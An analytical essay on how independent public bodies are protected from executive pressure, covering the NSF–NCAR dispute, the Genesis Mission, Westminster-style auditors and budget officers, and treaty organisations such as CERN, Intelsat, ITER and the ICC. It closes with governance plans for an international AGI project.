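The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, is an FFRDC that studies weather and climate. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, sponsors it. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit consortium of 129 colleges and universities, has run the center since 1960. UCAR works under a cooperative agreement rather than a management and operating contract. A cooperative agreement is a form of federal assistance that resembles a grant.

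On 16 December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced on social media that NSF would break up NCAR. He called it "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country". Neither NCAR nor UCAR had heard of the plan before his announcement.

Court filings later exposed the preparations. *Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a draft memo indicates Vought had approved the breakup by November. His staff wanted to keep the weather research and discard the climate research, but they had trouble telling the two apart. One official listed the atmospheric chemistry programme as useful for weather forecasting, while another wanted to act against it because its findings on greenhouse gases supported emissions rules that the administration opposed. NSF's leaders worried privately that the centre was "too large and complex to be nimble" when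 an administration's priorities changed, though Congress and the universities might have seen that as an advantage.

The first target was NCAR's supercomputing centre in Cheyenne, Wyoming, which served 3,752 researchers in a year and supports forecasts for the Air Force and the Navy. UCAR holds legal title to the centre, an unusually strong position for a contractor, but its agreements allow NSF to order UCAR to transfer the title to someone else.

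NSF promised to consult before it decided anything. In its *Dear Colleague Letter* of 23 January 2026, it asked whether there were better ways to manage NCAR and requested replies by 13 March. On 12 February, a month before the deadline, NSF told NCAR that it "has decided" to transfer the supercomputing centre. The letter also barred NCAR and UCAR from commenting publicly on the restructuring without an NSF official's approval. An NSF manager replied "Because NSF has said so" when UCAR's leaders asked him for the reason.

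UCAR sued on 16 March. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation*, UCAR called itself "collateral damage" in a campaign of retribution against Colorado. Trump had been pressing the state's governor, Jared Polis, to free Tina Peters, a former county clerk imprisoned for crimes connected with the 2020 election. Trump publicly attacked Polis the day before Vought's announcement.

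Judge R. Brooke Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Colorado stopped the transfer on 1 June in his *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to have reasons for what they do and to explain them. NSF argued that it had not yet made a final decision, because it had not chosen a new operator. Jackson answered that choosing a replacement was a separate step, and that officials had already told UCAR to start preparing the handover.

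He then found that the decision was probably unlawful because NSF had never explained it or criticised UCAR's work, and because it had ignored the roughly 2,500 replies to its own consultation. He also saw evidence that retaliation against Colorado had played a part, since the government took several other actions against the state in the same week. But the budget office had begun planning the breakup weeks before Trump's attack on Polis, so hostility to climate research may explain it just as well. Wyoming Public Media (2026) reported that Peters left prison earlier on the day of the ruling, after Polis commuted her sentence, and that nothing suggested a link between the two events.

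The ruling gives UCAR limited protection. It is temporary and covers only the supercomputing centre. NSF could read the comments, give a plausible reason and make the same decision again. A more careful administration would have given Jackson fewer grounds for his order, which he based on a law that governs nearly every federal agency rather than on UCAR's private status or its title to the building.

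A contractor running an Energy Department laboratory might do even worse, because disputes over federal procurement contracts usually go to a specialist court or board that can award money but generally cannot order an agency to keep a contractor.

The injunction also came too late to keep some of the staff. UCAR had lost eight people from the group that works most closely with the supercomputers, and at least half of them blamed its uncertain future. Another 25 had left other parts of the organisation. UCAR estimated that it would take between six months and three years to fill each vacancy and train the replacement. Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*, suggested that the damage might already be done. An administration can weaken a research centre to some extent just by announcing that it intends to.

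Congress could have blocked the breakup through its control of spending. Early in 2026 it rejected deep cuts to science and kept NSF's budget close to the previous year's, but it declined to protect NCAR, according to Skeptical Science's *The future of NCAR remains highly uncertain*. Congress did require NSF to brief it within 30 days on how the agency oversees its research centres, according to Science Societies' *Research Funding Holds Steady*.

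The Environmental Defense Fund has since filed a broader challenge, arguing that the administration has no authority to close the centre at all, as Clark (2026), in *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*, reported in August. In October UCAR was still managing NCAR, under an interim president (Merket (2026), in *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU*).

### Who commands the Genesis Mission?

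While the White House was planning to break up one research centre, it gave the Energy Department's laboratories a much larger role in AI. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to Rigzone's *Trump Issues EO to Launch DOE Led Genesis Mission*. The department is to connect its supercomputers, AI systems, data and scientific instruments in a single platform.

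The President's appointees run the Genesis Mission. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, makes Energy Secretary Chris Wright responsible for carrying out the mission and has Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, provide "general leadership". It also allows the Secretary to put a "senior political appointee" in charge of daily operations. Wright chose Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, and the mission draws on all 17 laboratories, as tEDmag reported. The contractors still employ the scientists and can advise Gil, but they have no vote on what the mission does.

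Private companies supply much of the technology. By the end of 2025 the Department of Energy had signed agreements with 24 organisations (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2026). They included the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, joined in May 2026 (MeriTalk, *Genesis Mission*, 2026). AMD is a partner in a new supercomputer called Lux, and Nvidia and Oracle are partners in two others, Equinox and Solstice (Department of Energy slides, 2026).

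The Genesis Mission grew quickly in its first year. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) described it in July as a $5 billion effort with contributions from several agencies. The Department of Energy chose nearly 300 projects that month. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that it added 18 awards in October for what it calls "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", bringing the first year's total to 297. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) put the larger, second-phase awards at $159 million.

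Some of the money may have come from other research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Either way, a laboratory contractor has little defence against such a diversion. If the department stops paying for a project and Congress has not set the money aside for it, the contractor has to find another sponsor or end the work.

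The mission's stated purpose is to apply AI to science, and it is not a project to build AGI, despite its references to superintelligence. But several proposals for a national AGI project would use the same laboratories. Under the standard contract, the government owns the data and software that a contractor first produces in running a laboratory, unless the department agrees otherwise. Model weights trained by laboratory staff would therefore probably belong to the government from the start.

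Companies that bring their own models can negotiate other terms. But once a company installs its weights on a laboratory's computers, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos in 2025, that copy is on a site the department owns and guards. Even if a contractor's employees run the machine, they need the department's permission to enter the building.

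## How do parliamentary systems protect auditors and other watchdogs?

The United Kingdom's chief auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG), depends on Parliament for the post and the budget, whereas a laboratory contractor depends on the executive for its contract and its money. Ministers cannot tell the C&AG what to examine. The C&AG is an officer of parliament, a type of watchdog common in countries that adopted the British system of government.

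These countries have no shared legal definition of the term. In 1989, a New Zealand parliamentary committee set out a strict one, under which parliament should create such officers rarely, only to check the executive's use of power, and only for work that parliament could do itself. The last condition is close to the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Buckley* that people chosen by Congress may do work that a congressional committee could do. New Zealand has kept its list to the Auditor-General, the Ombudsmen and an environment commissioner, but other parliaments have been less strict.

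### The British auditor

The UK Parliament created the post of Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG) in 1866 to check that departments spent money as Parliament had approved. For more than a century the government chose who got the job. The *National Audit Act 1983*, which began as a backbencher's bill, gave the Commons a part in the appointment and let the C&AG examine how well departments spent money, as well as whether they spent it lawfully. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* sets out the current rules on the post.

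- **Appointment.** The monarch appoints the C&AG at the request of the House of Commons. Only the Prime Minister can propose that request, and only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who is an opposition MP.
- **Term.** The C&AG serves for ten years and cannot serve again.
- **Pay.** The Prime Minister and the committee's chair settle the salary before the appointment. No part of it may depend on performance, and Parliament does not vote on it each year.
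- **Removal.** The monarch can remove the C&AG only if both Houses of Parliament ask.
- **Budget.** The C&AG and the chair of the National Audit Office (NAO), which employs the auditors, send an estimate to the Public Accounts Commission. This is a group of nine MPs, only one of them a minister. The commission can change the figures before it puts them to the Commons. It must consider the Treasury's advice but does not have to follow it.

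For two years after leaving office, a C&AG may not take a Crown appointment or work for a body they could have audited, so a minister cannot use the promise of such a job immediately after office to influence them.

The Prime Minister and the opposition chair each have a veto, so they must agree on a candidate. GAO's commission has no veto over the US President's choice, and in 2026 the President did not wait for its list. The British veto has a weak point, because the Act requires the chair's agreement but does not require the chair to come from the opposition. That requirement rests on the Commons' own rules and practice, which a majority of MPs could change.

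The removal rule, which *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011) traces to the 1866 law, also gives less protection than it appears to. It lists no grounds for dismissal, so Parliament could in theory dismiss a C&AG over an unwelcome report. A government with a Commons majority would still need the agreement of the House of Lords, where no party has a majority. The government could instead pass a law abolishing the post, which the Lords could delay for about a year but not stop.

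Before 2011 the bigger practical problem was an auditor with too much security. Sir John Bourn was C&AG for twenty years with no fixed term, and left in January 2008 after press criticism of his spending on travel and meals. The 2011 Act introduced the ten-year limit and gave the NAO a board. The board helps oversee how the office is run, but the National Audit Office's *Governance of the NAO* says that audit judgements remain the C&AG's own. The board's chair is appointed in the same way as the C&AG. Hansard's *National Audit Office* (2026) records Keir Starmer asking the Commons on 2 July to approve Michael Jary as chair.

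### New Zealand, Canada and Australia

The three countries' auditors-general have similar job security, but their governments have different amounts of say over appointments and money.

| Country | Appointment | Removal | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Governor-General, on the House's recommendation, for up to seven years | Governor-General, at the House's request, on stated grounds such as misconduct | The House decides what to request, advised by a committee that the Speaker chairs |
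| Canada | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders and with both Houses' approval, for ten years | Cabinet, for cause, at both Houses' request | Part of the government's ordinary budget |
| Australia | Governor-General, on a minister's recommendation that a parliamentary committee has approved, for ten years | Governor-General, at both Houses' request, for misbehaviour or incapacity | The government decides, after the committee has given its view |

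The auditors-general of New Zealand, Canada and Australia cannot serve a second term. In New Zealand, the parties by custom agree on a candidate before the House votes. Canada's cabinet has to consult the opposition but can go ahead without the opposition's agreement if the government has the votes in both Houses. In Australia, government members usually have a majority on the committee that approves the choice.

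### Whose parliament is it?

A Westminster parliament can let its officers do more than advise. British courts have no rule like the one in *Bowsher*, which kept executive power from an official whom Congress could dismiss. The UK's Comptroller and Auditor General is called a "comptroller" because the Treasury needs that officer's authorisation to draw money from the government's main account. New Zealand's Auditor-General can stop payments from a government bank account if they would be unlawful.

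But a Prime Minister normally leads the majority in the elected chamber, so an officer whom a simple majority could dismiss would have reason to please the Prime Minister, much as Chief Justice Burger feared that the head of GAO would try to please Congress. The opposition's role in appointments is therefore very important, as are removal rules that require the support of more than one party or chamber.

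Nova Scotia's government tried to weaken those protections in February 2025. The Canadian province's law let two-thirds of the legislature remove the auditor general for just cause. A government bill would have removed the just-cause requirement and let ministers block her reports in the "public interest". Premier Tim Houston's party held 43 of the 55 seats, more than two-thirds, so it could have dismissed the auditor general, Kim Adair, without cause. According to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME, Houston first defended the bill as matching the law in Alberta and Manitoba. A former Alberta auditor general and a Manitoba political scientist both said that was wrong. Houston may have been partly right about dismissal, since the report does not list Alberta among the provinces that require just cause, but neither province let ministers block reports.

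Houston withdrew the changes five days after introducing the bill, although he had the votes to pass them and no court had intervened. Adair, who had held a press conference, credited the withdrawal to a "groundswell of support" for her office. Convention worked here because people noticed in time and cared, which is harder to count on when a change is duller or a watchdog is less well known.

Alberta's governing party was able to replace the province's auditor general without changing any law. Doug Wylie was investigating claims of corruption in health contracts as his eight-year term neared its end, and he offered to stay two more years to finish. In November 2025, members of the governing party used their majority on a legislative committee to start looking for a successor instead, as CJME reported. The government denies wrongdoing, and nobody has proved the allegations in court. In July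 2026, Wylie's successor, Phil Peters, expected to finish the inquiry by the end of the year, according to Global News' *Alberta auditor general expects to finish probe into health-contracts*. By mid-November he would no longer give a date, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Alberta's auditor general can't commit to timeline on health-care contracts probe*. The change of auditor may have slowed the work, though large investigations often run late. A single fixed term would have prevented the argument over whether to keep Wylie, but his work on the inquiry would still have ended on the same day.

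### Seven weeks without a budget officer

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO) analyses the public finances and estimates the cost of MPs' proposals and, during election campaigns, of parties' promises. The first PBO, Kevin Page, took the job in 2008 after working in the Prime Minister's department. The government could dismiss him without cause, and paNOW's *PBO nominee Annette Ryan enters spotlight at a pivotal time* (2026) quotes him as saying that within a year "they were trying to fire me" for being too hard on it. He stayed until his term ended in 2013. In 2017 Parliament gave the PBO a seven-year term and protection from dismissal without cause.

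The reform did not deal with vacancies. When Yves Giroux's term ended in September 2025, the cabinet named Jason Jacques interim PBO for six months, which it could do without asking Parliament. Jacques soon called the government's finances "stupefying" and unsustainable. He later regretted the word "stupefying", and after the autumn budget he said the spending plan was sustainable in the long run. His term ran out on 2 March 2026 with no successor in place. Because the law gives the powers to the officer rather than the office, the staff could keep working on existing requests but could not accept new ones or publish anything (Lord, 2026, *The clock is ticking for Ottawa*).

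The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, accused Prime Minister Mark Carney of trying to "muzzle" the office and wanted Jacques to have the permanent job. Carney's cabinet nominated Annette Ryan, a senior civil servant, instead. The Commons approved her by 164 votes to 153, with the two largest opposition parties against (Morrison, 2026, *MPs approve Annette Ryan as next PBO*). She started on 22 April, a little over seven weeks after Jacques left.

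It is hard to tell whether the government wanted the gap. It had opened applications in November, and governments of both main parties have been slow to fill watchdog posts. Even Page, who had more reason than most to suspect the government, thought Jacques's language had disqualified him. In November 2026 Ryan, the government's choice for the post, publicly questioned its promise to spend less and invest more, according to The Canadian Press' *Federal government spending up $331.6 billion under Carney, budget watchdog says* (2026).

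The vacancy still stopped the office from publishing, though nobody had dismissed an officer or broken a law. A review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, praised the PBO's work but called "persistent delays" in appointments a risk to its independence. Jacques had commissioned the review on his first day, according to Canadian House of Commons committee evidence. The OECD recommended clear arrangements for timely appointments, interim officers with support from several parties, and an end to reappointment. Jacques suggested moving the legal powers from the officer to the office so that staff could keep publishing during a vacancy. GAO already works much like this, because an acting head from inside the agency takes over automatically.

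### Cutting the budget of Australia's auditor

In 2020 Australia's Auditor-General, Grant Hehir, published two reports that embarrassed Scott Morrison's government. One found that a minister's office had steered sports grants towards electorates the government hoped to hold or win. The other found that officials had paid about A$30 million for land near Sydney's new airport. The government's accounts valued the land at about A$3 million a year later. Hehir had asked for more money, but the October 2020 budget gave his office about A$14 million less than the year before, and the office planned fewer performance audits.

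The opposition accused the government of revenge. The timing looks suspicious, but the office's funding had been falling in real terms for years, so ordinary austerity may explain the cut. After months of criticism, the government increased the funding in the next budget. Hehir's job was never in danger, and he would have been very hard to remove. But Australia's parliamentary committee could only advise on his budget, whereas the British commission makes the final decision on the figures that go to the Commons.

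### An auditor on forced leave in Ghana

Ghana has an elected President, so it is not a full Westminster system, but it kept a British-style audit office and wrote the auditor's protections into its constitution. Nobody may direct the Auditor-General's work, and the Auditor-General can be removed through the same procedure as senior judges. Unlike most auditors, the office can also disallow unlawful spending and make the people responsible repay the money. One company, Softtribe, challenged the use of this power up to the Supreme Court of Ghana in *Softtribe Ghana Limited vs. The Auditor-General* (2025).

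Daniel Domelevo used that power against a senior minister in 2019 over payments of about US$1 million to a consultancy. A court overturned his order the next year. On 29 June 2020 President Nana Akufo-Addo told him to take the 123 days of leave he had built up since 2017. When Domelevo objected that this was unconstitutional, the President added 44 more days and put an acting auditor in his place. Domelevo returned in March 2021, and the President's office retired him at once, saying his records showed he was already over 60.

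On 31 May 2023, nearly three years after the order, a seven-judge panel of Ghana's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the nine civil society groups that had sued. Graphic Online's *Domelevo's leave unconstitutional* reported that the court declared both the forced leave and the acting appointment void. The court gave no further orders because Domelevo had already retired.

Supporters of the government told GhanaWeb (2023) that the President had only followed a predecessor who had also sent an Auditor-General on leave. If so, two Presidents had used the same gap in Ghana's strict removal procedure. Domelevo formally remained Auditor-General throughout his leave. He had stronger formal protection than his British counterpart, whose post Parliament can abolish by an ordinary law, but he needed a court to act within weeks. A court did act that quickly for Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor,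 who kept working while she sued.

### What these offices can compel

Most audit offices can demand documents and explanations. Some can also take evidence on oath, as Wylie's office did for a report on a failed laboratory contract in Alberta. *Auditor General finds failures in governance and procurement processes* (Auditor General of Alberta, 2025) drew on that evidence to criticise how officials had checked the deal, and put the wasted money at C$125 million over ten years.

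Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO) has a legal right to free and timely access to departments' information, except Cabinet secrets, most taxpayers' records and anything covered by legal privilege. However, the PBO has little means of enforcing this right. In the year to March 2026, the PBO made 102 requests and received full answers to 72, while eight got no reply (Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer, 2026). In November 2025, five departments missed a deadline for details of planned spending cuts. The PBO formally notified the Speakers of both Houses, and officials from the office then gave evidence to a committee. The departments eventually supplied the data, but too late for a timely analysis of the cuts.

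British C&AGs decide which value-for-money studies to carry out, and the 2011 Act gives them "complete discretion" in how they do their job. The law does not entitle them to question the merits of a government's policy aims, so they can report that a department bought unsuitable ships and overpaid for them, but not that the country should have no navy.

Ministers can sometimes stop an auditor from publishing. In 2018 Australia's Attorney-General used a power in the audit law, for the first time, to keep parts of a report on Hawkei army vehicles secret. He cited national security and the commercial interests of the manufacturer, Thales, which had also gone to court over the report. The Auditor-General, Grant Hehir, published what he could, without an overall conclusion on whether the vehicles were worth the money. Auditors are likely to face such restrictions more often when projects are more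 secret.

These officers cannot make a department change anything unless the law gives them special powers, as it does in Ghana and New Zealand. Otherwise, they report their findings and rely on MPs and the press to pressure departments to act.

### Has an officer of parliament ever run anything?

Auditors avoid running the programmes they audit, since nobody would trust them to judge their own work. Canada's Chief Electoral Officer, by contrast, is an officer of Parliament who runs a very large operation, organising federal elections and hiring some 200,000 temporary workers for each one. The House of Commons appoints the officer by resolution for a single ten-year term, and the officer can be removed only for cause and at the request of both Houses. The law also lets the officer spend what an election requires without waiting for Parliament to approve the money, so a government cannot leave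 an election without funds by delaying a budget.

This arrangement suits elections unusually well. Detailed laws settle most decisions in advance, and party representatives can watch the voting and the count. Every party also expects to be in opposition one day and wants a fair count when it is. A research programme would involve much more judgement about what to do next, and its sponsors might not want rivals watching.

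Governments have found it easier to move the office's investigator of electoral offences, the Commissioner of Canada Elections. Canada's Parliament is free to decide where the work of bringing election cases belongs, whereas *Buckley* would stop the US Congress from appointing someone to do it. The commissioner had looked into the governing Conservatives' campaign spending. In 2014 the Conservatives used their majority to move the commissioner from the Chief Electoral Officer's organisation to the public prosecutor's, over the Chief Electoral Officer's objections. The Liberals won the next election and moved the commissioner back under a 2018 law.

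## Can a treaty put a project beyond any one government?

A government with a parliamentary majority can rewrite the laws that govern its own watchdogs, as Canada's Conservatives did when they moved the elections commissioner. A treaty is harder to rewrite. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the founding treaty of the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, can be amended only if every member state accepts the change in writing.

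States create treaty organisations for projects that none of them could afford alone or would trust another state to run. A member that dislikes the result can still stop paying or leave, and the host state can send police into the organisation's buildings. Since 2025 the United States has also shown how much harm a government can do to a treaty organisation it never joined.

### How CERN works

The convention gives CERN legal personality in its member states, so it can own equipment, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A council of member states governs it. Each state may send two delegates but has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, but the budget needs two-thirds.

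CERN's council appoints a Director-General to run the laboratory for a set period. Appointment and dismissal both require the votes of two-thirds of all member states. CERN has about 25 members, so a government that wanted to dismiss the Director-General would have to persuade around 16 others. The Director-General and staff may not take instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. The council can expel a state that breaks its obligations.

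The delegates do take instructions, because they represent their governments. If the United States joined a similar body, its delegate would vote as the President directed. A treaty organisation therefore divides control among several executives.

CERN's members pay according to national income, on a scale the council resets every three years. Germany pays the most, about a fifth of the budget, and has the same single vote as the smallest contributor. The council can cap the share any one state pays, which limits how much CERN would lose if that state left.

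CERN's site straddles the border between Switzerland and France. The convention required an agreement with each host state and left the details of immunity to such agreements. In a presentation on its governance, CERN (2017) listed the protections it had obtained, including immunity from national courts and inviolable premises, which Swiss and French police need permission to enter.

Governments may have found these terms easier to accept because particle physics had little immediate military or commercial value. The convention keeps CERN out of military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. An AGI project would have to keep secret its most important result, the model weights, and every member would have a military interest in them.

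### Votes by use at Intelsat, and parts instead of money at ITER

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, gave the United States much more power. The US, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it under interim agreements in 1964. Members invested in the system and paid to use it. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The US started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and a limit on new members' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent.

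Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percent on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. But if the members were deadlocked after 60 days over matters such as the budget or launches, 8.5 percent was enough, and the Europeans could no longer block the decision. In practice the members agreed unanimously on most things.

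COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 US law, managed the system and hired the contractors. The allies accepted American control partly because the US had promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU bears about 45 percent of the construction cost and each of the others about 9 percent. They contribute mostly by making parts at home and shipping them to France. Each member's industry learns to build the technology, and no member can easily finish the reactor alone. Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, when European governments were cutting most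 other scientific ties with Russia.

The reactor also can't be finished until the slowest supplier delivers. In 2006 the members expected to switch it on in about ten years, and the current plan is to start research in 2034. In-kind contributions would protect an AGI project less than they protect ITER, because a member that had supplied only the chips could leave with a copy of the finished weights, while no member can leave with a copy of a reactor.

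### Refusing to pay, or leaving

A large contributor can pressure an organisation by withholding its dues. In the 1990s the United States ran up a large debt to the United Nations, and Congress then offered to pay much of it if the UN made changes. In 2000 the other members agreed to cut the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent.

Withholding contributions failed at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. When UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member in 2011, older American laws required the US to stop paying, which cost the agency more than a fifth of its budget. UNESCO did not reverse its decision, and the US lost its vote in 2013. At CERN, too, a state generally cannot vote once it owes more than two years' contributions. Losing its vote does little to deter a government that no longer cares about the organisation's decisions.

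Congress can also withhold the money when the President wants to pay. In December 2007, about a year after the US signed the ITER agreement, Congress provided roughly $11 million of the $160 million that George W. Bush had requested for the project.

CERN's members can leave by giving notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year. Spain left in 1969, mainly to save money, and returned in 1983. CERN could manage without Spain, but an organisation that depended on one member for half its computers might not survive if that member left.

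On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. They included the 1992 climate convention, to which the Senate had consented. Two weeks later the US completed its exit from the World Health Organization (WHO), with about $260 million in dues unpaid. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it made payment a condition of leaving, but the WHO had no practical way to collect.

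### How US law lets a President leave a treaty

The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty but does not specify how to end one. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end a defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether a president can end a treaty alone. Four justices thought the dispute was political and that courts should not settle it, and a fifth thought it was too early to rule because Congress had not formally opposed the President.

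Presidents have since left several treaties on their own authority, and Congress has had little success slowing them. In 2019 it required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory to observe military forces. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and the Justice Department concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional. A 2023 law forbids the President to leave NATO without an Act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could pass a similar law for an AGI treaty, but nobody has tested the NATO law in court.

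A President could also weaken an AGI treaty without leaving it. Under several proposals, member countries would ban companies from training the most powerful models outside the joint project. An international body probably could not directly impose that ban on American companies. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit refused to treat decisions made under an ozone treaty as binding law in American courts, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. A US agency would therefore have to enforce the ban, and after *Slaughter* the President could probably dismiss its leaders at will.

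### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which has 125 member states, tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The US does not host the Court and is not a member, so it has no vote and owes no dues. It has still put pressure on the Court through banks and technology companies.

The dispute is about jurisdiction. The Court claims authority over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. It has investigated the war in Afghanistan, including the conduct of American troops, and in 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The US argues that an international court cannot try citizens of a state that has not accepted it. In *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marc Weller connects this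 objection to an old principle that states must consent before an international body judges them. He argues, however, that any state may already try foreigners for the gravest crimes, so states should be able to pool that power in a court.

Trump authorised the sanctions on 6 February 2025, beginning with the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the end of that year they covered eleven judges and prosecutors. An American company that provides services to any of them risks a large fine, and its staff risk prison. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, immediately lost the use of her credit cards, and an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device, according to Newsday. Khan said a bank froze his former wife's account after he sent her money for their children, Courthouse News reported.

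These sanctions on individuals slowed the Court but did not stop it. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft's president denied that the company had cut off services to the Court. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw, and that prosecutors lost time in the first months because they were unsure what the rules allowed. In October 2025 the Court announced that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, which a German public company develops. Brussels Signal (2025) reports that Osvaldo Zavala Giler, who is responsible for the Court's IT, admitted the change would be "expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term".

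The US then sanctioned the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, in August 2026, according to a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (OFAC, 2026). On 9 October the US sanctioned the Court itself. The new measures cut the Court off from American banks and technology companies and from using dollars, according to *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026).

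A temporary licence lets companies keep the International Criminal Court running for 180 days, so the US sanctions will take full effect on 7 April 2027. The State Department said it wanted to give member states time to address American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

Foreign suppliers are also at risk. The US can punish a non-American company for causing an American one to break sanctions rules, and can sanction a company that gives a listed person material support, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Publishes Regulations to Implement the Executive Order Imposing Sanctions*. Some suppliers may have stopped working with the Court before they had to. The Russian trade press article *Америка бьет по Европе* (CNews, 2026) reported in September that the Dutch cloud company ProcoliX had given up its contracts with the Court.

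The EU could respond to the US sanctions on the Court by using its "blocking statute" to forbid European companies to comply, but those companies would then have to choose between breaking European law and risking their American business. Three of the judges are suing the US government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

Member states were due to discuss the sanctions in the week of 30 November, and played down the threat in public. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that several diplomats said privately that the Court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be clarified. If the members narrow that power, the US will have changed the Court's jurisdiction without being a member.

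An international AGI project would be even more exposed to this kind of pressure. The Court can change its office software, at some cost, but an AI laboratory in Geneva would need huge numbers of advanced chips, most of which American companies design. The US government could bar those companies from selling chips to the laboratory or maintaining those it had already bought.

### The host's power over the site

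A host state promises to treat an international organisation's premises as inviolable, but the organisation has no army to enforce that promise. In January 2026 Israel demolished buildings at the East Jerusalem headquarters of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The UN considered the compound inviolable, while Israel said it no longer had immunity.

A host has lawful powers as well. ITER must follow French nuclear safety law, and in 2022 the French regulator held up assembly of the reactor vessel until it received more safety evidence. A host can also refuse visas. In 2025 the US refused them to Palestinian officials who wanted to attend the UN General Assembly in New York.

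An AGI project could spread its data centres over several countries so that no host government could seize them all. But if each site held a complete copy of the weights, a host government could run the model without the other members by seizing only the site on its own territory.

### Three plans for a shared AI project

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for several ideas. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an international AI research effort modelled on CERN. The European Commission used the phrase in February 2025 for its plan to help pay for very large computing centres in Europe, which researchers and companies would share. Companies would presumably keep the weights of any models they trained there. A closer copy of CERN would give each state one vote, put the computers at a site under a host agreement, and have a duty to publish its work. Publishing would be dangerous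 if the project built AGI.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a body that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively, share the benefits equitably and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else. Companies could still build narrow AI for specific tasks. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to this and how they would enforce it.

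*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that supports the same plan, adds security clearances, closed facilities and an isolated network. New systems would go ahead only after "world leaders and AI experts" had decided they were safe. As the sole developer, the consortium would hold the weights at its own sites. An isolated network would make the weights hard to steal remotely, but it would not stop the host country's government from seizing them.

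Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed plan, called "Intelsat for AGI", and presents it as tentative work in progress. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the supply of chips: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI.

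| Plan | Who votes | Who holds the weights | Where the computers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close copy of CERN | Member states, one vote each | The organisation, with a duty to share its results | At a site under a host agreement |
| MAGIC | Member states oversee it collectively | The consortium | In closed facilities on an isolated network |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries, by size of investment; the US has 52 percent | Each founder holds an encrypted part | Half in the US, half in other founding countries |

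Under Forethought's plan, the other eight founders would share 15 percent of the equity. Another 10 percent would go to countries that followed the project's rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. The US could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

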